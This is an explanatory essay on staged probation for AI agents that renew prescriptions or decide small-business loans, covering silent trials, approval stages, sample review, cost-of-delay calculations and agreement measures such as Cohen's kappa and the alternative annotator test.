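# Probation for AI agents in medicine and finance: what an agent should show before it decides alone

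## What a probation for an AI agent is

A probation for an AI agent is a period in which the agent works on real cases with limited authority, which grows only when the agent passes tests that people set in advance. For example, the agent may renew prescriptions or decide which businesses get a loan. In the early weeks, its decisions have no effect. Later, they take effect once a person approves them. If the agent keeps passing its tests, it eventually decides most cases alone, and people review those decisions only afterwards or not at all. The test between one stage and the next is called a gate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default".

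### Deciding and advising

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no agreed definition of an agent and lists common features instead: some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. A probation concerns only agents that are built on an AI model, gather information, reach a decision and can carry it out through software tools.

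An agent's tools determine whether it can only advise or can also decide. A program that reads a scan and prints a probability only advises, because nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts on the number. A program with permission to send a prescription to a pharmacy, or to release money from an account, can decide, though the underlying model may be the same. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (the systems it may touch and the transactions it may execute) from its autonomy (how far it chooses when and how to act), and both depend on the deploying organisation's choices. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, treats autonomy as a setting of that software that operators can adjust for each task and tool. Turning an adviser into a decider may therefore take only a changed permission, which makes a staged probation practical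 but also easy to skip.

In medicine the change has begun, under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the state's pilot as the first state-approved programme in the US in which an AI system may legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. After the first five months' results were out, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still in the loop. In finance, McKinsey's *When can AI make good decisions?* describes agents that handle a loan application from end to end, but the lender is imaginary and the article names no real one that works this way.

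### The stages, and one loan application

The running example is an invented lender that receives about 500 applications a month from small businesses, for loans of up to $250,000. Its agent reads the application, the accounts, the bank transactions and the credit report, then approves the loan, refuses it or hands the case to a loan officer. Handing a case over is called escalation, and the share of cases the agent decides itself is its coverage. An agent that escalates 100 of the 500 applications has a coverage of 80%.

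One applicant is a bakery that wants $60,000 for a second oven, at 10% interest over five years. The repayments would be about $15,300 a year. The bakery has about $24,000 a year left after its running costs, which is 1.57 times the repayments, and the lender requires at least 1.25 times. But a single hotel buys much of the bread, and its contract runs out in eight months. Without the hotel, the $24,000 would shrink to about $15,000, slightly less than the repayments. If the agent refuses the loan, the effect on the bakery depends on the stage the agent has reached.

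| Stage | Who decides | What the organisation records | Who bears the harm of an agent's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on past cases | Staff, who decided long ago | The agent's answer, the old decision and any known outcome | Nobody |
| Silent trial | Staff, who cannot see the agent's answer | Two separate decisions on the same live case | Nobody, while the answer stays hidden |
| Approval stage | A person, who sees the agent's proposal | The proposal, the person's verdict, any change and the reason for it | The customer, patient or organisation, if the approver misses the error |
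| Retrospective review of every case | The agent, except in escalated cases | The agent's decision, the reviewer's later verdict and any correction | The same people, at least until the reviewer catches it |
| Review of a sample | The agent, except in escalated cases | The reviewer's verdict on sampled cases; for the rest, the agent's log, outcomes and complaints | The same people, perhaps for good |

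In a test on past cases, the lender takes the bakery's file from its archive. An officer approved the loan three years ago, and the bakery has paid on time ever since. The lender needs a reference standard, which is a rule for what counts as the right answer. If it has chosen repayment, the agent's refusal is an error. If the officer had refused the loan, there would be no repayments to check, and nobody could say whether the agent was right to refuse it too. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for some of the decisions.

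Testing an agent on archived cases is quick and puts nobody at risk, but new cases can differ from old ones in ways nobody thought to check. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a severe example from a children's hospital. A model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery scored 0.90 on past cases it had not trained on, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients between August and December 2020, it scored 0.50. The team suspected changes in the patients' ages and in which kidney was obstructed, but adjusting for those barely helped. Most of the drop came from the image files, because many of the new images were in a different format from the old ones. When the team saved the new images in the old format, the score rose to about 0.85.

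The team found this in a silent trial, in which the agent or model runs on live cases while staff neither see nor use its answers. Hospitals also call this "shadow mode", and banks call it a "parallel run". If the bakery applied today during such a trial, the officer would approve the loan, the agent's refusal would go into a log that the officer cannot open, and the bakery would buy its oven. The case would count as a disagreement when calculating the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which agent and human reach the same decision.

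At the approval stage, the officer sees the agent's proposed refusal, with a paragraph about the hotel contract, before deciding. The officer may overrule the refusal, or may accept it because it is already there and sounds reasonable, a tendency known as automation bias. An agreement rate from this stage therefore means something different from one in a silent trial, where the officer and the agent judge without seeing each other's answers. If the officer accepts a wrong refusal, the bakery is harmed even though a human signed the decision.

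Once the lender moves to retrospective review, the agent itself sends the refusal, and an officer reads the file the next day. The officer can still write to the bakery with an offer, though by then the owner may have gone to a more expensive lender. A wrong approval is worse for the lender, because it has already paid out the money. When officers review only a sample, say 5%, they read 25 of the 500 files each month, and there is a 19 in 20 chance that nobody reads the bakery's. The lender will probably hear about a wrong refusal only if the owner complains, because a bakery that never got the loan cannot default on it and so won't worsen the repayment figures.

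Real programmes may skip stages. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) has three phases and starts at the approval stage. Physicians check prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before they are issued, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are issued, and then 5–10% of renewals each month.

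Who is liable for an error is a separate question from who is harmed by it. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra have proposed licences for medical AI. According to Penn LDI's summary, *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the licence is restricted, and developers would become liable as the system's autonomy grows. Actual contracts can be less clear about who is liable. The Utah agreement leaves injured patients free to pursue claims against the company, but according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the company's terms of service disclaim liability.

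An agent can be at different stages for different kinds of work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a separate ladder for each skill, so the lender's agent might renew existing credit lines under sample review while officers still approve each loan to a first-time borrower. An agent moves up only if people are correcting its output less often than before, the correction rate is now low, and a named human authorises the move. It moves down automatically when quality drops. Weber and Taneja work for a company that builds such a system. Their small trial, which had 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and used a language model as the judge, did not test the promotion rule, so the scheme is best read as a detailed proposal.

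Published scales of autonomy overlap with these stages, but similar labels can mean different levels of oversight. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the agent contacts the human "approver" only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or reaches an action that requires consent. An officer at the approval stage of a probation, by contrast, sees every decision.

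### Ambiguous and high-value decisions

Probations matter most for decisions that are ambiguous, high-value or both. McKinsey proposes sorting decisions by risk and by the judgement they require, automating simple ones such as checking the status of a claim, and keeping "ambiguous or high-stakes decisions" with people. Its article offers no data on where to draw the line. An organisation that wants to give an agent more of these decisions needs a way to find out whether the agent can handle them.

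A decision is ambiguous when competent people who study the same file reach different conclusions. The bakery's loan is an example. An officer who expects the hotel to renew its contract will approve the loan, while an equally experienced colleague will say that the lender should not rely on a contract it has no part in. Similarly, if a patient who takes sertraline for depression reports a better mood but poor sleep and asks for another 90 days' supply, one careful doctor may renew it and another may want to see the patient first, in case the dose needs changing. Human-human agreement, the share of such cases on which two qualified people agree when they judge separately, is therefore important for interpreting an agent's score. If two officers agree on only 80% of files like the bakery's, an agent that agrees with one of them on 80% may be doing about as well as a colleague would.

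A decision is high-value when an error would do serious harm or be hard to undo. Suppose a firm asks the lender for $250,000 against forged invoices. The case is unambiguous, because any officer who rang the supposed customers would refuse, but if the agent approves the loan, the money is gone within hours. A medical example involves apixaban, a drug against blood clots that is on the Utah pilot's list of renewable medicines. A patient who asks for more of it and mentions black stools may be bleeding internally, and few doctors would dispute that someone must look into this before the patient carries on as usual. Renewing the drug without asking about the symptom could be fatal, but a flat refusal is also dangerous, because stopping the drug abruptly raises the risk of a stroke. The agent should escalate the case quickly.

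An average error rate can hide a large loss when some cases are worth far more than others. An agent that decides 499 of the month's 500 applications well but pays out on the forged invoices has an error rate of 0.2%, yet it may have lost the lender more than a dozen poor decisions about bakeries would. This is why serious errors, those that cause large or hard-to-reverse harm, are counted separately from other disagreements. IMDA likewise treats reversibility as a factor in an agent's risk and calls for human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

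### Where the idea comes from

Teaching hospitals have long worked this way with people. A supervisor decides how closely to watch a trainee for each task and patient, and gives the trainee more freedom over time. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student taking the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student do that alone and judge the result from the student's summary, but might reconsider if the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. The article also notes that supervisors often make these decisions implicitly and under pressure from service needs.

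Medical educators have tried to make decisions about trainees' independence explicit by dividing clinical work into "entrustable professional activities", units that a supervisor can hand over one at a time. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan. Trainees first only watch, then work while a supervisor checks every item, then work with only the key items checked, and finally practise independently. The sequence for an agent is similar. Supervision in practice is looser than the scale suggests. In *Implementing a logbook on entrustable professional activities in the final year*, a pilot study in Germany, many students described a sensible progression from drawing blood to taking histories to whole activities, but supervising physicians admitted that they gave too little direct supervision.

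Hospitals also hand over the final decision last. According to *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility*, almost all of the pathology training programmes surveyed let residents draft diagnoses under "oversight", a loose form of supervision. None let them sign out and issue a report that way, and many said the task was not open to trainees at all. Residents under oversight could therefore advise on a diagnosis but not decide it. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* applies the same logic to AI systems, arguing that competence depends on context and that a model may pass examination questions but still fail on local protocols or an ambiguous patient narrative.

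When a bank replaces the system behind its accounts, it commonly runs the old and new systems side by side for a while. Both process the same transactions, the old system remains the official record, and staff trace the mismatches before the bank switches over. A silent trial borrows this arrangement, but its mismatches are harder to interpret. Two ledgers should show the same balance, so a difference means that one of them has a fault. When a loan officer approves the bakery's loan and the agent refuses it, the lender can't tell from the difference alone which of them was wrong, or whether either was.

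## Whether to require a probation: the arguments for and against

A probation is expensive. In a silent trial the lender pays for an agent that does no useful work, and at the approval stage the lender's officers still read every file. There are five main arguments for requiring a probation anyway. They do not all support the same kind of probation, and one of them, taken strictly, implies that the agent should never decide alone.

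### Scores that do not carry over

An organisation buying an agent usually knows only how the agent scored on test cases from elsewhere. If such scores often fail to predict performance on the buyer's own cases, the buyer has to watch the agent handle those cases before relying on it.

One well-documented failure is a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, but at Michigan the model scored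 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a harder test. Michigan's result was not unusual, though. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside validations of the model and found a score of 0.65.

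Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same systems. But the health systems needed very different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to raise the alarm at a risk score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients than it expected. So a developer's scores sometimes hold at other sites, but a hospital can't tell whether they will until it tests the model on its own patients.

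*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of language models' test scores with their performance in use. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read short medical scenarios and judged what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed. Some could consult one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, less often than people without them.

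The usual tests did little to predict this. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on exam questions while the people using them scored below 20% on the study's scenarios. When a language model played the patient, it did better than the real participants, and its results on a given scenario only weakly predicted theirs.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split the fall from 95% to 34% into three parts. Replacing the doctors' tidy descriptions with patients' own words accounted for 12 points, and replacing a single message with a conversation accounted for 19. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what people did with the advice, which no set of questions can measure. They warn that these are rough figures from one study.

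An agent that decides alone would still depend on what a patient or loan applicant chooses to tell it, so a loss like the first 31 points is plausible. Much of the other 30-point loss might disappear, because the agent would act on its own answer. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores mislead, but it probably overstates how far an autonomous agent's performance would fall below its scores.

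Later models show a similar gap even between two kinds of test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that ten models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of medical guidelines, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios built from real laboratory cases. They were fairly good at picking out the relevant facts about a patient (0.770 on average) and poor at turning them into a recommendation (0.160). The materials were all in Chinese and no patient was involved, so the results are not direct evidence of live performance. They do suggest that a buyer should ask what kind of test produced a score.

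### What the files leave out

An agent learns how an organisation works from documents and data. Staff also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, which may emerge only when they and the agent handle the same live case. In the bakery's case, an experienced officer may know that the hotel has kept the same suppliers for 20 years and always renews its contracts in the last month. The agent has no record of this, so it sees only that the contract is about to expire.

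Local routines can matter as much as local knowledge. The second Epic model can't give a reliable score in the first hour of care without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. Wong and colleagues found that about 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan had no reliable score before the condition set in. At Emory, in Atlanta, the share was about 10%. A hospital that looked only at the model's accuracy on the patients it scored would not notice how many lacked a reliable score.

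Reading the files more carefully does not always help. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues ran an experiment at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no significant rise in the number of illnesses detected.

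Missing facts explain only part of this. Giving the model the symptoms that the physicians had noted improved its advice, but this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The live comparison therefore showed a weakness that better record-keeping would not have fixed.

The argument does not justify a long approval stage after a silent trial, because the trial is enough to reveal unwritten rules. Some unwritten rules are also bad. If loan officers habitually distrust applicants from one part of town, the lender should want to discover the habit without teaching it to the agent. Staff therefore need to explain why they disagree with the agent, and sometimes they should change their own practice.

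### One error in thousands of cases

Suppose the lender has 20 loan officers, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the accounts of seasonal businesses. On average, one officer misunderstands them, and 5% of seasonal applicants are misjudged. If one agent with the same 5% chance replaces the officers, the average doesn't change, but the agent misjudges either all seasonal applicants or none. If the officers err independently, the chance that all 20 make the mistake is practically zero.

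This is a reason to limit how many cases a new agent can affect, especially if the organisation could absorb a few bad decisions but not hundreds. The argument depends on the agent treating similar cases alike, which is only partly true of language models. Bean and colleagues describe two participants who sent a model very similar accounts of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

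When an agent repeats an error, the error is easier to find. A fault that affects every seasonal business will show up in the first few such files, and one correction may fix it for all of them. A short probation is therefore good at catching faults in common kinds of case, but much worse at catching rare harms. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya and estimated that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

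### Reversible trials and permanent harm

If an organisation holds back a good new agent, it loses some months of savings and can release the agent later. If it releases a bad one, some of the harm may be permanent, because a lender won't recover money it paid out against forged invoices and a doctor can't undo a fatal bleed. Waiting also brings new information, so it can be worth the lost savings even when the agent is probably good.

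The argument holds only if the delay itself does no harm, or harm that can be repaired. That is roughly true for the bakery, which can wait three weeks for its oven, but in an emergency ward waiting can kill people too. A trial can also become hard to reverse for ordinary business reasons. If the lender dismisses most of its officers during the approval stage to save money sooner, it will have nobody to take the work back when the agent fails.

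### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision harms a person, somebody should be able to explain it, correct it and pay for the damage. An agent can't do this, so a person or organisation must answer for its decisions, and nobody can do that responsibly without knowing how the agent behaves. A probation lets them learn this and leaves a record of what people accepted and overruled.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made many of these arguments in a letter to Utah's AI office about prescription renewals. It warned that injured patients may struggle to find out who is responsible, and asked regulators to require records of what the system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. It also wanted every renewal to remain the responsibility of a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances".

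That last demand goes beyond a probation. If a clinician must consider every patient, the agent can never leave the approval stage, however well it performs. A weaker principle would require only that someone be responsible for the system as a whole, as a hospital is responsible for its laboratory machines although no doctor repeats each blood test. Whoever took on that responsibility would rely on evidence from the probation to justify it. The choice between the two principles is a moral and legal one that error rates cannot settle. But the stricter principle also depends on reviewers examining each case properly, and Public Citizen itself warns that pressure for speed can turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Someone would then be accountable for each decision, but patients would have little protection.

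### Objections

While a probation runs, some people go without help the agent could have given them, and this loss is greatest where human help is scarce. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the richer countries of the OECD. Delay can matter even where doctors are plentiful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. A probation can also cost patients money. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) compares an app that costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine, with a dermatologist's visit at $150 to $300. The market research firm IDC (2026) says that there are too few qualified people to supervise everything, and that failing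 to automate a well-understood task "may itself become a due diligence problem".

The objection assumes that the agent helps, which is often not yet known. In the Kenyan trial, half of the 103 clinicians received advice from a language model. Their notes improved, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the effect was between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. The patients who went without the tool during those three months probably lost little. An approval stage also delays people less than the objection suggests, because they still receive the loan or prescription once someone approves it. The objection is stronger where nobody is available to approve it, and an organisation there may reasonably move sooner to checking only a sample.

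Another objection to probation is that experienced loan officers and doctors also make mistakes and disagree with each other, yet no employer has them spend three months making decisions that nobody acts on before letting them decide. If the agent is already better than they are, requiring this test of it leaves decisions with the people who make them less well until the test is over.

New professionals do face long tests, however. Eric Bressman, who co-wrote the proposal to license medical AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*) that prescribing systems should meet standards like those for doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. An exam result is also weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's. A medical exam covers a small part of the job, and it works because the people who pass have usually learned the rest in training.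 In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), a model did little better on real cases resembling exam questions it had answered correctly than on real cases in general. The objection does establish that the agent should not have to be perfect. It is fair to compare the agent with the people who would otherwise decide the same cases, including their inconsistency.

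The third objection is that an agent that earns authority by agreeing with staff is rewarded for repeating their mistakes, while one that judges better than the staff will fail its probation. The developers of the first Epic model in effect trained it to recognise sepsis when clinicians did, although clinicians miss cases. Careful research can have the same problem. In their 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues could count a case as sepsis only if clinicians had eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom everyone overlooked did not count as a miss. In lending, an agent could match the loan officers on nearly every file by reproducing their prejudice against one part of town.

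This is a strong objection to promoting an agent on agreement alone, but a probation can use other tests. The Nigerian study combined physicians' judgements with laboratory results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of the patient. Skipping the probation would not remove the bias either, since an agent trained on old decisions would still have it and fewer people would be checking. Disagreements can still show which files deserve a second look. The objection is hardest to answer for refused loans, where selective labels may leave the lender with little but human judgement to compare the agent against.

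Finally, models change faster than careful trials can finish. Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024 and published in February 2026, when the models in the study were more than a year old. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and the first outside validation across several health systems appeared more than three years later. On this view, the results of a probation apply to an outdated product, and customers wait for a better one in the meantime.

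But most of that lag comes from academic research, and a lender can read its own log the next morning. When a new model arrives, the lender can reuse the test files, the reference standard and the list of known serious errors, so re-testing should take less time than the original test. Old models also stay in use longer than the objection implies. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the first Epic model. If a supplier replaces its model too often for a customer to finish a test, the customer should insist on a fixed version or keep the agent at the approval stage.

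### What waiting is worth

The disagreement over delay is partly about amounts, and a simple calculation shows which ones matter. Suppose the lender has 10,000 cases to decide. Human review costs $20 a case and catches every serious error. Without review, each serious error costs $50,000. The lender thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent's serious error rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100.

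Reviewing all 10,000 decisions at $20 each costs $200,000. If the lender automates immediately, it should expect one serious error, costing $50,000, from a good agent, or 100 errors, costing $5 million, from a bad one. With a 10% chance that the agent is bad, the expected cost of immediate automation is 0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $545,000, so review is much cheaper. If that chance falls to 1%, the expected cost drops to 0.99 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $99,500, and automation is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 3%.

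The lender can reduce its doubt by watching the agent work. A good agent makes a serious error in 1 case in 10,000, and a bad one in 1 in 100. One case without a serious error is weak evidence that the agent is good, but 241 in a row lower the chance that it is bad from 10% to 1%. At 500 applications a month, those cases take about two weeks and cost $4,820 to review. If the lender automates after a clean run and otherwise keeps reviewing every case, its expected total cost is about $113,000, well below the cost of automating at once or of reviewing all 10,000 cases.

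The result depends mostly on the 10% chance of a bad agent, which accounts for $500,000 of the $545,000. That 10% is a judgement, and a supplier and a cautious risk manager could easily choose numbers on opposite sides of 3%. Even at 10%, immediate automation becomes the cheaper option if a serious error costs less than about $18,300. The calculation also leaves out delay. If waiting for review costs the applicant or patient more than $34.50 a case, full review is no longer cheaper than immediate automation. A small lender might still prefer review, because a $5 million loss could close it, and an average does not reflect that.

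The least realistic assumption is that reviewers catch every serious error. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found that health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the model's suggestions to follow. In Kenya, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert, and judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to the advice unjustified. Those clinicians were weighing advice rather than approving an agent's decisions, so the figures don't give a catch rate for reviewers, but they make perfect review hard to believe. With the original 10% doubt, full review still beats immediate automation if it catches more than about 37% of serious errors. Poor review also weakens the evidence, because a missed error looks like a clean case. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, the lender needs about 483 apparently clean cases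 to reduce its doubt to 1%, twice as many as before.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the cases. Suppose the agent fails only on forged invoices, and the lender receives an application containing them twice a year. A run of 241 files without an error will probably not include one, so the lender will have good evidence of how the agent handles ordinary applications but almost none of whether it detects fraud.

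## What to measure: agreement, errors and outcomes

A run of 241 clean files is evidence only if someone can tell a clean file from a bad one. The lender can judge this in four ways: compare the agent's decisions with one officer's, compare them with an expert panel's, count only the serious errors, or wait to see which borrowers repay. Each measure can pass a poor agent or fail a good one, in different circumstances.

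| Yardstick | What it is good for | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with one decision-maker | A quick, cheap check on whether the agent does what staff do now | One answer is far more common than the other, or the decision-maker is erratic or wrong |
| Agreement with an expert panel | Smoothing out one person's quirks | The experts share an error, or the file lacks a fact they need |
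| Serious error rate | Keeping rare, costly mistakes visible | Dangerous cases are too rare to appear, or the agent avoids errors by escalating or refusing nearly everything |
| Later outcomes | A check that does not rest on anyone's opinion | Refused cases have no outcome, and the other outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck |

### Agreement with one officer

The agreement rate is easy to collect because the lender's officers have to decide the applications anyway. Utah's prescribing pilots report figures of this kind. But if the officers approve 90% of applications, an agent that approves everything without reading any of them will agree with the officers 90% of the time.

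Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It compares the observed agreement rate, p_o, with p_e, the rate that chance alone would produce if agent and officer each kept their usual share of approvals but spread them over the files at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the agent that approves everything, the chance that both approve is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the chance that both refuse is 0.1 × 0 = 0, so p_e is 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

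Another agent approves 90% of applications, as the officers do, and agrees with them on 91% of files. Its agreement rate is only one point higher, but the agreement expected by chance is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. This means the agent achieved 9 of the 18 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

High agreement has also been misleading in real comparisons where most answers were the same. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six language models with experts who rated summaries on several qualities. The experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small open model, also gave mostly top scores, and in 87% of cases it matched the other raters at least as well as a human expert did. The other models did so in about 45% of cases. Yet across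 all the qualities, Mistral-v3's scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.12, where 1 is perfect).

### False approvals and false refusals

Kappa still combines two kinds of disagreement that cost different amounts. Consider 1,000 applications, of which the officers approve 900 and refuse 100, and assume for the moment that the officers are right. Three agents could each agree with them on 91% of the files:

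| Agent | False approvals (of 100 files that officers refused) | False refusals (of 900 files that officers approved) | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 90 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Strict | 0 | 90 | 0.64 |

For a loan like the bakery's, a false refusal costs the lender at most about $16,500 in interest over five years, while a false approval could lose most of the $60,000. The lender would much prefer the strict agent to the lenient one, and kappa happens to rank them the same way here. With prescriptions, an agent could have a high kappa and still make the worse mistake. If nearly all requests for apixaban are safe to renew, a strict agent that refuses some patients who need the drug puts them at risk of a stroke.

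Reporting the two error rates separately exposes the balanced agent's weakness. It refuses only 5% of the applications that officers approve, but it approves 45% of those they refuse. Kappa also varies with the share of applications that officers approve, even when the agent's error rates stay the same. At a lender whose officers approve 98% of applications, an agent with these error rates would have a kappa of about 0.25. A gate should therefore set separate limits for false approvals and false refusals, with kappa as a supplement.

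### How often people agree with each other

An agent may also disagree with an officer because the officer is wrong. Suppose every file has a right answer and an officer finds it 80% of the time. An agent that is always right will agree with that officer on only 80% of files, so a gate that required 90% agreement would shut it out. A second officer who is equally good, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, will agree with the first on 68% of files, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%.

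Experienced people disagree more than their managers expect. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a financial firm whose customer accidentally sent one application to two offices and received very different quotes. Kahneman had measured such differences at a large insurer. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise*, 48 underwriters, who set the price of policies, assessed the same series of cases in 2015. Kahneman says in an interview reposted as *so thats noise and you find variability* (2018) that the cases were realistic and routine for these specialists. He measured disagreement as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two.

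strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters' premiums, as when one sets $9,500 and another $16,700. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. Executives had expected about 10%. These figures come from one company and concern prices, so they can't be converted into an agreement rate for loans, since two underwriters who are 55% apart on the premium may both want the customer. But the figures are a good reason for a lender to measure how much its own officers agree before it judges an agent against them.

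In a clinical task described by Calderon and colleagues, six people, whom they class as skilled but not expert, scored images of skin lesions for five features that can indicate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each scored nearly all of 500 items on a scale from 1 to 6. Two raters' scores differed by 0.44 points on average, and the correlation between them was 0.77. The raters agreed fairly well on most items, but they were not interchangeable.

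Specialists can differ more widely. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, cite earlier studies in which eye doctors looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Compared with expert grading of photographs, the doctors found 33% of cases in one study, 34% in another and 73% in a third. Whether an agent that found 60% did better or worse than doctors would depend on which study it was compared with.

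### The alternative annotator test

A fairer gate is that the agent should agree with people as well as they agree with each other. Calderon and colleagues turned this into a statistical procedure, the alternative annotator test. They designed it for researchers who want a language model to label texts or images in place of people (annotators), but a lender could run it with three officers:

1. The officers and the agent judge the same files separately. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.
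2. The lender sets one officer, Anna, aside. For each file, it checks whether Anna or the agent agrees with more of the remaining officers. A tie counts for both.
3. It works out how often the agent did at least as well as Anna, and how often Anna did at least as well as the agent.
4. It subtracts a discount from Anna's share, because the agent is cheaper. The agent beats Anna if its own share is higher than her reduced share by more than luck would explain.
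5. It repeats the comparison with each of the other officers, correcting for the number of comparisons. The agent passes if it beats at least half of the officers.

Suppose that on 100 files the agent does better than Anna on 8, Anna does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the agent scores 88% and Anna scores 92%. With a discount of 20 points off Anna's score, the agent has to beat 72%, which it does easily. With a discount of 10 points, it has to beat 82%, and it fails because a six-point lead on only 100 files could be luck.

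The result can thus depend on the discount. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled people and 10 for untrained crowd workers, because experts cost the most to replace. That may suit the labelling of research data, but in lending or medicine it would make the test most lenient where the people are most expert. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the user can justify them, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. A discount of zero would not work either, because an agent exactly as good as Anna would then nearly always fail. The lender has to decide how much worse than its officers an agent may be, and defend the figure.

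In the original experiments, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of ten datasets. But the results varied within a single job. On the skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A lender should likewise test first-time borrowers and renewals separately.

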